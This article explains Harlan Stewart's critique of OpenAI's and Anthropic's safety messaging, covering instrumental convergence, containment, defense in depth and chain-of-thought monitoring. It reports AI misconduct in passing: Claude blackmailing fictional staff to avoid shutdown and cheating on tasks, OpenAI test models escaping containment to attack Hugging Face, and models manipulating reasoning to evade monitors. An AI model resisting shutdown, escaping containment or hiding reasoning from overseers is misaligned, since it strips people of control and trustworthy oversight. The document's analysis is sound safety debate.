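# Harlan Stewart's criticism of AI companies' safety claims

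## Who is Harlan Stewart, and what does he want AI companies to say?

Harlan Stewart is Head of Outreach at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that argues for a worldwide halt to developing the most capable AI systems. He comments on how AI companies describe the dangers of their work, often on the social network X and occasionally at greater length. His longer criticisms concern OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Stewart thinks both companies acknowledge a danger to humanity and then discuss it in ways that excuse continuing their work.

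Stewart's argument uses four terms. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Alignment* is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Frontier AI* means the most capable models at a given time. A *pause* is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI, by one company or by international agreement; people could still use existing systems. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do. Stewart worries about the next step, when the systems are far better than any human and nobody knows how to align them.

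### From teaching mathematics to MIRI

Stewart came to the subject late in 2014, when he came across James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, in a used bookstore. He wondered why nobody was talking about its arguments, and then thought that somebody should get more people talking about them. He told this story in 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who published the conversation as *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*.

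Stewart holds a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics from Texas State University and taught mathematics for a year. According to MIRI's staff page, *Harlan Stewart*, he then did research at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, where he co-authored a survey of thousands of researchers about where the technology is heading. He joined MIRI in 2024 and, in *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), introduced himself to readers as a former mathematics and programming instructor who would be running the newsletter. He criticizes AI companies mostly by comparing what they publish with their earlier statements or their predictions, and seldom draws on technical research of his own.

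Although he expects AI to end in catastrophe, Stewart has also argued against alarm when he thought the evidence for it was false. In early 2026, screenshots spread from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), in which the agents seemed to be plotting to communicate in secret. Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots and posted on X that much of the material was fake, as 9to5Mac reported. According to Reason (2026), he found that one of the posts may never have existed and that the other two were linked to human accounts that were marketing something. He also told Fortune (2026) that humans had probably written some of the site's content.

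In a 2024 newsletter, Stewart wrote, citing Politico, that not all the leading AI labs seemed to be honouring voluntary agreements they had made at the AI Safety Summit. He added an update on this point after seeing more discussion of it, according to his page on MIRI's blog.

### Why MIRI turned to persuasion

MIRI had changed direction shortly before Stewart arrived, and his job exists because of that change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI took up the alignment problem. It spent most of the following years building a community around the problem or doing technical research on it. Nate Soares, then head of the institute, wrote in December 2020 that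 the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* why the institute had put policy and communications ahead of research since 2023. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, made the leaders more pessimistic. The public and politicians were also more receptive to the warnings than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on TIME magazine's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

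Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in a footnote to the same update. She thought research remained the institute's comparative advantage. She also thought the debate lacked technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and decision-makers inside the labs, and that MIRI could do more good by supplying them than by making philosophical arguments to the public. Stewart does the public-facing work that Thiergart thought would do less good.

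In MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba, then communications manager, wrote that the aim was to persuade the major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". The main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers, but she also wanted to reach the general public because elected officials respond to voters. MIRI also made a less dramatic request, asking governments and labs to build an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures that would let them halt dangerous development later if they chose to. Duleba wrote that humanity should build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely, and that it would be tragic if it never did.

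MIRI has held to this position. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. The short book for general readers that Duleba had planned became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. It came out in September 2025 and immediately became a bestseller, according to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

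The strategy also called for blunt language. Duleba rejected advice to be more diplomatic, to stay within what politicians already find acceptable, and to save up credibility. She wrote that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but give a watered-down version in public, and she did not think that approach could win measures as drastic as the ones MIRI wants. A colleague made the same point in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, writing that the staff need people to take their words at face value. Stewart asks something similar of the companies. His employer had already adopted the rule for itself, and had lost some invitations and goodwill as a result.

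### Two different estimates of the risk

Shapira asks each guest for a "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Stewart split the question in two before answering.

| The question | Stewart's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it, all things considered, that superintelligent AI kills everyone? | 60 to 90% |
| If someone built a superintelligence tomorrow with current methods, how likely is a disaster? | Probably over 90% |

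Stewart said 75% when Shapira pressed him for a single figure. By then Shapira had changed the question slightly, to the chance that within a couple of decades the future universe holds less value than the past one did. That figure is still in the middle of Stewart's overall range, and it is the one people are most likely to quote.

The second estimate is higher because it takes for granted that somebody builds the thing. The overall estimate also covers the futures in which nobody does, or in which people wait until they have better methods. Stewart said that most of his optimism comes from the chance that "maybe we won't do that". A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that disaster can come only from a superintelligence built with current methods, and put the chance of disaster in that case at exactly 90%. Then:

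overall risk = (chance that someone builds it with current methods) × 0.9

An overall risk of 75% implies about an 83% chance that someone builds superintelligence with today's techniques. The two ends of his range, 60% and 90%, imply about 67% and 100%. Both simplifications push these results up, since disaster might also arrive by another route and his second figure was "over" 90%. At 75%, then, there is at least a one-in-six chance that the world avoids building superintelligence this way. A pause would increase that chance, which is why he puts his effort into public argument despite his bleak forecast.

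Stewart acknowledged that these estimates are not measurements, and said he gave a range to describe his beliefs more precisely. Other people who know MIRI's arguments well reach very different estimates. The first commenter on Duleba's strategy, for example, puts the chance of doom this century below 20%, even without a global pause. The commenter's main objection is that MIRI relies on analogies and rarely makes predictions that could be checked before the catastrophe. This is a serious objection to the confidence of the estimates, but it has less force against much of Stewart's writing, which complains that companies have been unclear about their own beliefs.

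### What he asks of the companies

Stewart made his requests most fully in a 2025 essay, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. He wants companies to acknowledge the threat of human extinction plainly every time they speak to policymakers or the public. He gives "lights out for all of us" as an example of a euphemism they should avoid. He takes his standard from OpenAI's own people, citing the blog posts that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote before the company existed and the announcement of its superalignment team, a since-disbanded group that worked on aligning superintelligence.

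He also wants the companies to explain in detail how they see the alignment problem, including where they disagree with the strongest versions of the arguments that it is extremely difficult. And he wants them to stop racing to build superintelligence. He describes the race as a gamble with humanity's survival that humanity has neither been told about nor agreed to.

In the conversation with Shapira, he added that company leaders should commit in advance to what evidence would make them change course, because a person with a fortune at stake can easily decide that a vague threshold has not been reached. He would also like them to stop dismissing a pause and start debating how one might work, for instance by discussing the draft treaty written by MIRI's technical governance team. He did not insist on optimism, and would have been content to hear Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, say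 that a pause would be very difficult but that it would be good if someone could make it work. By Stewart's account, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had said essentially that at the World Economic Forum, and Stewart thought it was a good message.

Stewart's demand to stop the race concerns companies' conduct, while most of his other demands concern what they say. He makes this distinction himself at the start of his essay on OpenAI's page, where he says that he disagrees with both the company's strategy and how it communicates that strategy. Shapira similarly distinguishes "object-level" criticism, that someone is wrong, from "meta-level" criticism, that they are arguing badly. A company could meet Stewart's demands about speech but not conduct if it told every legislature that its product might kill everyone and then built it anyway. Likewise, a reader who thinks his 75% figure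 is far too high can still agree that a company which has warned of extinction in one place should not leave the word out in another.

Stewart admits that objections to a company's public message are hard to separate from objections to its plan. When a company gives scientific uncertainty as its reason for continuing to build, that statement is both part of its message and its justification for the plan. He was glad that OpenAI had published its page and invited disagreement, and he agreed with the broadest message of Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology", that the stakes are very high and things could end very badly. But he told Shapira that AI is "not a normal industry", and that the public should therefore expect a high level of openness and intellectual honesty from it.

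Stewart generally speaks for himself when he makes these criticisms. MIRI published the OpenAI essay in a series whose pieces carry a notice that they do not claim to speak for the whole institute, and Shapira said on air that Stewart was representing only himself. But Stewart wrote the 2024 newsletters for MIRI. On X he posts under his own name, and he describes the account as a place for "sometimes serious takes and sometimes jokes". The most substantial of his posts to appear outside X is his January 2026 reply to Amodei's essay, a short list of objections that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

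## What does he find wrong in OpenAI's account of its safety approach?

Several points in that January 2026 post go back to the essay MIRI published on 31 March 2025 about OpenAI's safety page. The page was only a few weeks old at the time. By 7 March, Nolan (2025) had reported on another critic's response to it in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

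OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists the principles the company follows in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every mental task at least as well as a person. Stewart objects to how the company describes the pace of progress, how it reasons from uncertainty, which of its own past warnings it leaves out, and whom it expects to prove their case.

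### "Continuous" progress

OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which it calls the "continuous" view. Its safety plan depends on this view. If progress is continuous, engineers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so releasing a model helps safety. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

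On the same page, the company predicts a world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s" and expects AGI's transformative effects to start within a few years. Stewart finds this prediction reasonable but cannot reconcile it with the reassurance.

Forecasters use "continuous" in a technical sense, and Stewart quotes the definition from AI Impacts, where he used to work. Progress is continuous if new results are about what you would expect from the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, one advance delivers at once. The group's chart of computer chess shows a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years.

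This definition does not depend on speed. If an ability has doubled every month for several years, another year on the same trend multiplies it by 2¹², or 4,096, without any discontinuity. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a loop, would not strictly be a discontinuity according to AI Impacts, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one to people living through it.

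Stewart therefore argues that continuity in the technical sense is not reassuring, because being able to predict that "the situation will be insane" does not make it safe. He suspects that OpenAI may mean "slow and gradual", a common misreading of the term, but that meaning does not fit centuries of change in a few years. He calls the result "doublespeak" because OpenAI describes the transition as gradual and manageable while also saying it will transform the whole world almost at once. In his view, OpenAI does this because it keeps making decisions its earlier views would condemn and needs to have changed its mind about something, but has no consistent position that would justify those decisions.

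Stewart overstates the contradiction somewhat. OpenAI says the transformation will start in "a few years", but gives no date by which the world will be as different as it describes. Stewart reports this correctly when he first quotes the prediction, but a few paragraphs later he describes the centuries of change as happening within those few years. He also doesn't consider another meaning of "continuous". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a passage that appears in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, describes continuous progress as a world that gets very powerful AI before it gets incredibly powerful AI. OpenAI's "series of systems" fits that meaning well.

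Even in Christiano's sense, continuous progress does not support OpenAI's conclusion, because the gap between the two stages can still be short. Trial and error requires enough time to notice what went wrong with one system and fix it before the next one arrives. The systems also have to be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. The post *continuous takeoff is a bad name* treats this similarity between past and future progress as the real point in dispute. An S-shaped curve is continuous but very hard to extrapolate without data from both sides of the bend, while a regular staircase is easy to predict even though it jumps at every step.

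Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

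OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), later wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expects the current path to bring "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years compared with those since 2023, with AI increasingly driving its own development. This does not strictly contradict the 2025 page, because a jump in the everyday sense can still lie on a trend line. But OpenAI had presented steady growth as an advantage for safety, while Pachocki gives the expected pace as a reason for "extreme caution". That supports Stewart's objection to the reassurance, but not his theory of a company in a public-relations corner. He offers that theory as an impression, and careless wording would explain the reassurance equally well.

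### Uncertainty as a reason to build

The first of OpenAI's principles is "embracing uncertainty", which the company explains as treating safety as a science and "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Stewart draws the opposite lesson from this uncertainty. He thinks that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that.

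Stewart argues that science does not oblige anyone to build machines smarter than humans. He gives the example of the theory that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. He says the last 50,000 years of life on Earth already support this theory, citing the large animals that went extinct around the time humans reached their regions. Researchers could test it further by building such machines and competing with them, but he argues that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that will probably kill everyone.

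Stewart reads too much into OpenAI's sentence when he takes it to imply that only building frontier models produces meaningful evidence. The words "rather than just" allow for theory, and OpenAI also describes testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities.

Pachocki makes a better case for learning by building than the 2025 page does. He writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been linked to general progress in AI. His two examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Nobody could study that reasoning until there were models that produced it. Stewart does not address this kind of evidence in his essay. He says only that there are options other than never building superintelligence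 and building it as fast as possible.

Stewart's argument is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible. OpenAI can learn from a flawed chatbot because everyone survives its flaws. The company accepts that a future model's risks might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits". In that case it would probably test the model in controlled settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed. All of these measures restrict the use of a model that already exists, but Stewart wants developers to wait before making it.

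Zvi Mowshowitz also criticised the page, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He supported iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but thought its value depended on OpenAI also using it to learn when to stop. By September 2026 Pachocki was writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which comes closer to what both critics wanted, though he gave no threshold for doing so.

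### The tobacco and oil advertisements

Stewart thinks OpenAI's language resembles two old advertisements. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee claimed in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", published in 1954, that the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life, and that numerous scientists questioned those statistics. The oil company Mobil wrote in a 1997 advertisement about global warming that science would probably provide more answers within a decade, but "We just don't have this information today."

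The comparison with the tobacco committee and Mobil fails if the charge is denial. They cast doubt on harms that other people had reported, while AI companies have announced the danger themselves. "Lights out for all of us" may be a euphemism, but it is hardly reassuring from a chief executive talking about his industry's product. Even on the page Stewart criticises, OpenAI warns that AI might undermine human control and mentions "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", although, as he points out, it never names extinction. OpenAI's uncertainty is also more genuine, because the tobacco committee was disputing statistics about actual smokers and nobody has statistics on superintelligences.

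The comparison is stronger when it is about how a company responds to uncertainty, and here Mobil is the closer match. Mobil carried on with its business while telling readers that better information would arrive in time. OpenAI likewise continues to build more capable systems, and expects to gather "a lot of evidence" as it does so.

Climate scientists could study the climate without Mobil selling more oil, but OpenAI maintains that safety researchers need more capable models to do their work. If so, OpenAI has a better reason to continue than Mobil had. But if Stewart is right that developers could learn enough to hold off on building those models, OpenAI is creating the danger in order to measure it.

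### Warnings missing from the page

Stewart also complains that OpenAI left out problems it had acknowledged before. The company cites research in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws as an example of a safety method that improves as models improve. Stewart dates that research to June 2022. A year later, OpenAI announced that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence" because people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, but the 2025 page does not include this statement.

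OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem. It writes that developers "must develop alignment methods that improve rather than break" as AI becomes more intelligent, which implies that some methods will break. It warns against assuming "alignment by default" from current training. It also cites newer work than the critiques, including the use of its o1 model's reasoning to improve that model's own alignment. Stewart quotes none of this. Still, his complaint is about how plainly the company speaks, and a general reader would learn much more from the blunt 2023 sentence than from the 2025 wording.

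His other example is containment. To keep control of autonomous AI agents, OpenAI proposes "remote monitoring, secure containment, and reliable fail-safes". Stewart calls this common sense, but adds that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could probably get around nearly any security measure humans design. Altman had said something similar in a 2015 blog post, which listed possible precautions such as developing AI only on computers cut off from networks and requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that they would work for "anything except accidental errors", because humans would always be the weak link.

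In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). This shows that containment can fail even against systems that are not superintelligent.

OpenAI's broader answer to such failures is "defense in depth," which means stacking several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, they will all fail together one time in 10,000. But if the same skill defeats every safeguard, the combined failure rate stays close to one in ten. Mowshowitz raises this objection, arguing that an AI able to get past one of OpenAI's safeguards could mostly get past the others. He would count the extra safeguards as at most one more chance to stop it.

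OpenAI does not appear to have replied to Stewart directly, and its representatives did not respond when Nolan asked for comment on the page's critics. One OpenAI employee, answering a different critic, said that the leaders of all the AI companies have updated their views as the field has changed, which makes sense when people keep learning. That would answer Stewart if OpenAI had said which views it had dropped and why. OpenAI did explain its change of view on GPT-2, the language model it initially withheld in 2019, but it gave no reason to be more hopeful about containment than Altman was in 2015.

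The company has since become more forthcoming. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. OpenAI's *Research and releases* also lists a framework for disclosing misalignment in its models, published with six initial reports.

### Who has to prove their case

Stewart worries most about the assumption that AI will solve the alignment problem for its makers. OpenAI believes that people can use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but admits this is "not yet proven". Stewart considers the plan circular, because you could only trust an AI to work on the alignment problem if you knew it was really trying to solve it, and the alignment problem is how to get an AI to reliably try to do what you want.

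OpenAI's plan requires AI to become capable of solving alignment before a misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe, with enough time in between to put the solution to use. Stewart argues that nobody knows where these two capability levels are, how far apart they lie, or whether they are meaningfully different. If AI reaches the dangerous level first, or reaches both at once, a company working toward the solution will reach the dangerous level before it can put the solution to use. Continuous progress does not remove the problem, because capabilities can improve smoothly and still reach the dangerous level first.

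OpenAI's best reply is that no single system has to solve everything. People already use AI to find flaws in AI output, and each generation might help align a slightly stronger one. Stewart's thresholds fit this step-by-step version less well. But people would still have to check the work as the models outgrow them, and OpenAI's own evidence on that is discouraging. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and reports that its reliability is "progressively diminishing". The newest models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes to repair the method, but it currently falls short of OpenAI's stated need for methods that become more effective as models improve.

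Before the page appeared, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, had already expressed doubts about leaving alignment to AI. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), which gives his personal views, he expected AI to help safety researchers a great deal but rejected the plan of building an expert AI researcher, having it solve alignment and only then deploying AGI. He expected progress to be continuous, so he thought there would be no buffer between the arrival of such a researcher and the wide use of powerful agents in high-stakes settings. OpenAI finds this continuity reassuring, but for Barak it is a reason the plan would fail. He is much less pessimistic than Stewart, however, and argues in the same piece that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

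Stewart concludes from the gaps in the plan that OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards. He argues that when a company says it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity, does not know how to control it and thinks it could cause extinction, it is up to the company to show that its creation will not kill everyone, not up to critics to show that it will.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related charge within days of the page's appearance. He praised most of it but objected to its account of GPT-2, which attributed OpenAI's caution in 2019 to the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage wrote on X that none of the caution rested on that belief, and that the company had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He is a better witness on this point than Stewart because he took part in the discussions about the release and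 Stewart did not. According to Nolan, Brundage thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern.

Stewart does not specify what would count as showing that a superintelligence is safe. Taken literally, his standard might be impossible to meet, since engineers cannot prove that a complex system will never fail. Pachocki more workably proposes that developers build "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. He also wants widely mandated safety bars for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Under these rules, a developer would have to show that its system is safe enough before going further, much as Stewart demands.

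Pachocki has not given up the plan that Stewart calls lethal. The first of OpenAI's three stated priorities includes building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. Pachocki doubts that people will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how AI applies its training to new situations without help from more powerful AI. He also makes a version of the race argument, since he believes that automating research is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the shared safety bars exist.

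## Does Dario Amodei's essay misrepresent its critics, as Stewart says?

Amodei published his essay on 26 January 2026, ten months after Stewart's piece on OpenAI. In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as humans. He worries that such AI might act on goals of its own, that people might use it for mass destruction or to seize power, and that it might wreck the economy or change the world too fast. He believes humanity has good odds if it acts decisively and carefully. Stewart objects mainly to the pages on the first danger, which Amodei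 calls "autonomy risks", and to the essay's opening advice on how to talk about risk.

In the post that thezvi reproduced, Stewart says these parts repeat a messaging strategy that the AI industry has used for two years. He lists four tactics:

1. Discredit critics by misstating their arguments and making them look crazy, without saying which critics you mean.
2. Dismiss their arguments as too "theoretical", and define "empirical evidence" so narrowly that the only choice is to push ahead and see what happens.
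3. Reverse the burden of proof, so that critics must prove your project will destroy the world.
4. Predict superhuman minds within years while suggesting there is time to align them by trial and error.

Stewart was kinder in conversation, telling Shapira that it was good for Amodei to explain his views at all, given how low the bar is among AI leaders. He also called Amodei a good writer and particularly liked the essay's point that AI has kept getting more powerful while people talked of bubbles and hype. Stewart thinks the public needs to understand both that AI is getting more powerful and that such power is dangerous, and that it can be risky to convince people of only the first.

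### The unnamed "doomers"

Amodei advises people to avoid "doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and he thinks a backlash was bound to follow.

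Stewart told Shapira that Amodei defines doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable, but this omits the broader half of Amodei's definition. Stewart answers the narrower half well, saying that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would be relaxing instead of trying to prevent it. A prediction of doom can be self-fulfilling if it persuades people that nothing can help, but Stewart is trying to persuade them to stop building.

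However, Amodei later uses "inevitably" in a second way, when he says that many doomers believe training powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power or deceive humans. This claim is about what happens if someone builds powerful AI, and it is much closer to what MIRI says. Stewart's own estimate for that case, assuming current methods, is over 90%, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unqualified. Stewart's remark about relaxing doesn't rebut this claim, since someone can be sure that powerful AI would be deadly and still campaign to stop its construction.

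The same passage supports Stewart's complaint about the labels. Taken alone, the warning about quasi-religious thinking might refer to a few cranks online, and Amodei does acknowledge that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. But when he says that many doomers hold the power-seeking argument, and then spends several paragraphs rebutting it, he applies the label to the people best known for that argument, without naming them. He does name the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in a footnote, as someone who holds the opposite view, that AI can't go rogue, to show that this position is not a straw man. A similar footnote citing Yudkowsky and Soares would have let readers check his account against theirs. Amodei knew whom to cite, since according to Shapira he had long conversations with Yudkowsky and others at MIRI in 2014.

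Amodei says that extreme demands lead to backlash. Stewart finds it odd that Amodei warns of a backlash while calling people quasi-religious, because the name-calling adds to the backlash. Zvi Mowshowitz blames the backlash mostly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei offers much evidence about the cause. Amodei's objection to language that sounds like science fiction is also strange, since his essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and considers whether an AI might exterminate humanity because it thinks it is playing a video game. He does, however, make the same complaint about people who speak of AI as salvation.

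### Is the argument too theoretical?

Amodei mainly criticises a version of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would tend to seek them. An AI that wants to prove a theorem or design a drug would benefit from having more computers, having money to buy them and not being switched off. Stewart thinks the idea matters because people have few other ways to predict the behaviour of a mind that doesn't exist yet and whose goals they don't know.

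Amodei doesn't use the term, and presents the argument in terms of training. As he describes it, developers train a model to achieve many goals in many environments. Gaining power helps in most of them, so the model generalizes from this and develops either a desire for power or a habit of reasoning that leads it to seek power. It then treats the real world as one more task and seeks power there at humanity's expense.

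Amodei objects that this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat stories turn out to be wrong. He says that the way models generalise from their training has repeatedly surprised researchers, and that more than a decade of working with models has made him sceptical of predictions from first principles.

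Stewart answered in his conversation with Shapira that theory and evidence cannot be cleanly separated. Any forecast needs some theory of how past observations bear on the future, particularly when it concerns something nobody has dealt with before. He also thinks people can observe instrumental convergence throughout nature, games and human society. Stewart said that if Amodei knows of something that disproves it, he should share it.

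Amodei's own forecasts support the first of these points. He expects AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if a decade-long trend continues, but he can't know whether it will without a theory. He also makes a theoretical argument for worrying, which he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic position. He argues that models already behave in strange and unplanned ways, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and in a powerful enough system they could threaten humanity. He says people can see the danger without a specific story about how this would happen. He rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, but he considers it a real risk that will be hard to address. Stewart's post does not indicate that Amodei accepts this much.

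The post is also unfair about what Amodei counts as evidence. He reports that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in an experiment where it learned that they were about to shut it down. In another experiment, Claude cheated on tasks after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began misbehaving in other ways. Amodei defends such experiments against critics who dismiss them as artificial, arguing that real training might contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. He also hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can reveal how it would act in situations nobody can test. He therefore accepts a fairly broad range of evidence, although all of it comes from existing models.

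The deeper disagreement is about what instrumental convergence means. Stewart thought Amodei probably missed the point by tying it to what an AI learns in training. As Shapira put it, the claim is about which plans work. An AI good at finding effective plans will know that taking power is often effective, however its developers trained it.

Amodei could accept this and still ask why an AI that knows such a plan would carry it out. A programming assistant might understand that seizing more computers would help it finish a job, but simply write the code because its training shaped it to do that. Many capable people likewise know what power could get them and don't pursue it.

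Stewart answers that an AI that chooses actions by their results will do better than one that doesn't. He compares a general who has won battles with an actor who has convincingly played generals in films. Companies want AI that makes scientific breakthroughs and plans better than any human strategist, so he expects them to build AI that chooses actions by their results. This is a good reason to expect AI that plans well, but a weaker reason to expect AI with ambitions beyond the task it was given. Neither Stewart nor Amodei settles whether planning well would lead to such ambitions.

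### One goal or many

Amodei says the pessimists' argument contains a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". Consequentialist here means choosing whatever actions best bring about the desired outcome.

MIRI called this a common misconception and posted a reply by Yudkowsky, which Mowshowitz quotes. The standard thought experiment involves a superintelligence that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky says the number of things it wants makes no difference, and that he and others used one because it is easier to explain. An AI with a single goal picks the action that should produce the most paperclips. An AI with several goals can combine them into one score, for example:

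score = 2 × expected paperclips + 3 × expected staples + 1,000 × expected mechanical clocks

More metal, energy and control would raise this score just as they would raise the number of paperclips. Stewart made the same point to Shapira without the arithmetic, saying that someone who wants three things can put them all in one sentence and call that the goal. He added that people hear that a mind is complicated and assume its motives will cancel out, but "complexity doesn't make things work better".

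This addresses the words "single" and "narrow" but not the rest of Amodei's sentence, because an AI that adds up outcomes and picks the highest total is already a clean consequentialist. Amodei says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that, and pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from. Later training is thought mostly to select among these, and it can also teach a model how to carry out a task instead of leaving the model to work out the means from the end.

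Stewart doubts that anyone knows this. He said researchers can observe what a model does but have little insight into what drives it, and the cause of its behavior might be very alien. He also doubts that a mixture of motives would last. If he could make a version of himself that craved less sugar or was less addicted to Twitter, he would probably do so, and he sees no reason to expect an AI to refuse.

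Amodei is wrong to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, because his critics argue for it openly. Mowshowitz, for example, expects the psychological complexity of today's models to disappear as their limitations are overcome. He may be mistaken, but findings about current models can't prove what more capable ones will be like. Amodei also writes that AI systems become more coherent over long tasks as they improve, which is a step in the direction his critics predict.

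### Proof, or better evidence?

Stewart writes that the industry demands "definitive proof" of catastrophe before it will change course. Amodei uses that phrase to accuse pessimists of treating their argument as a proof, and he doesn't say that he would need one to act. He says that "much more significant action" would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might help. He thinks there is a decent chance that the world will eventually reach that point.

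Shapira noticed the problem during the conversation, read the passage aloud and suggested a charitable interpretation, that Amodei isn't convinced and is saying what would convince him. "Perhaps so," Stewart replied, acknowledging that he was combining two sentiments from different parts of the essay. He still thought it strange to fault an argument for not being proof. Stewart had just repeated his tobacco comparison, but he allowed that Amodei might be influenced by his financial incentives without meaning to deceive anyone.

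Amodei also sets different standards for companies and governments. He says a "credible risk of danger" is enough for Anthropic to make significant sacrifices voluntarily. He wants more evidence before governments impose burdens on everyone, because some of those affected doubt the risk and might be right, and because badly designed rules can backfire. Stewart's post leaves out this distinction.

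Stewart made a better case in a follow-up addressed to Amodei, which Mowshowitz also quotes: "You flipped the burden of proof." In 2023, Anthropic wrote that signs of a pessimistic scenario, in which making AI safe is extremely hard or impossible, "may be sudden and hard to spot", and that it should therefore act as though it might be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". Stewart compared this with Amodei's condition for stronger action.

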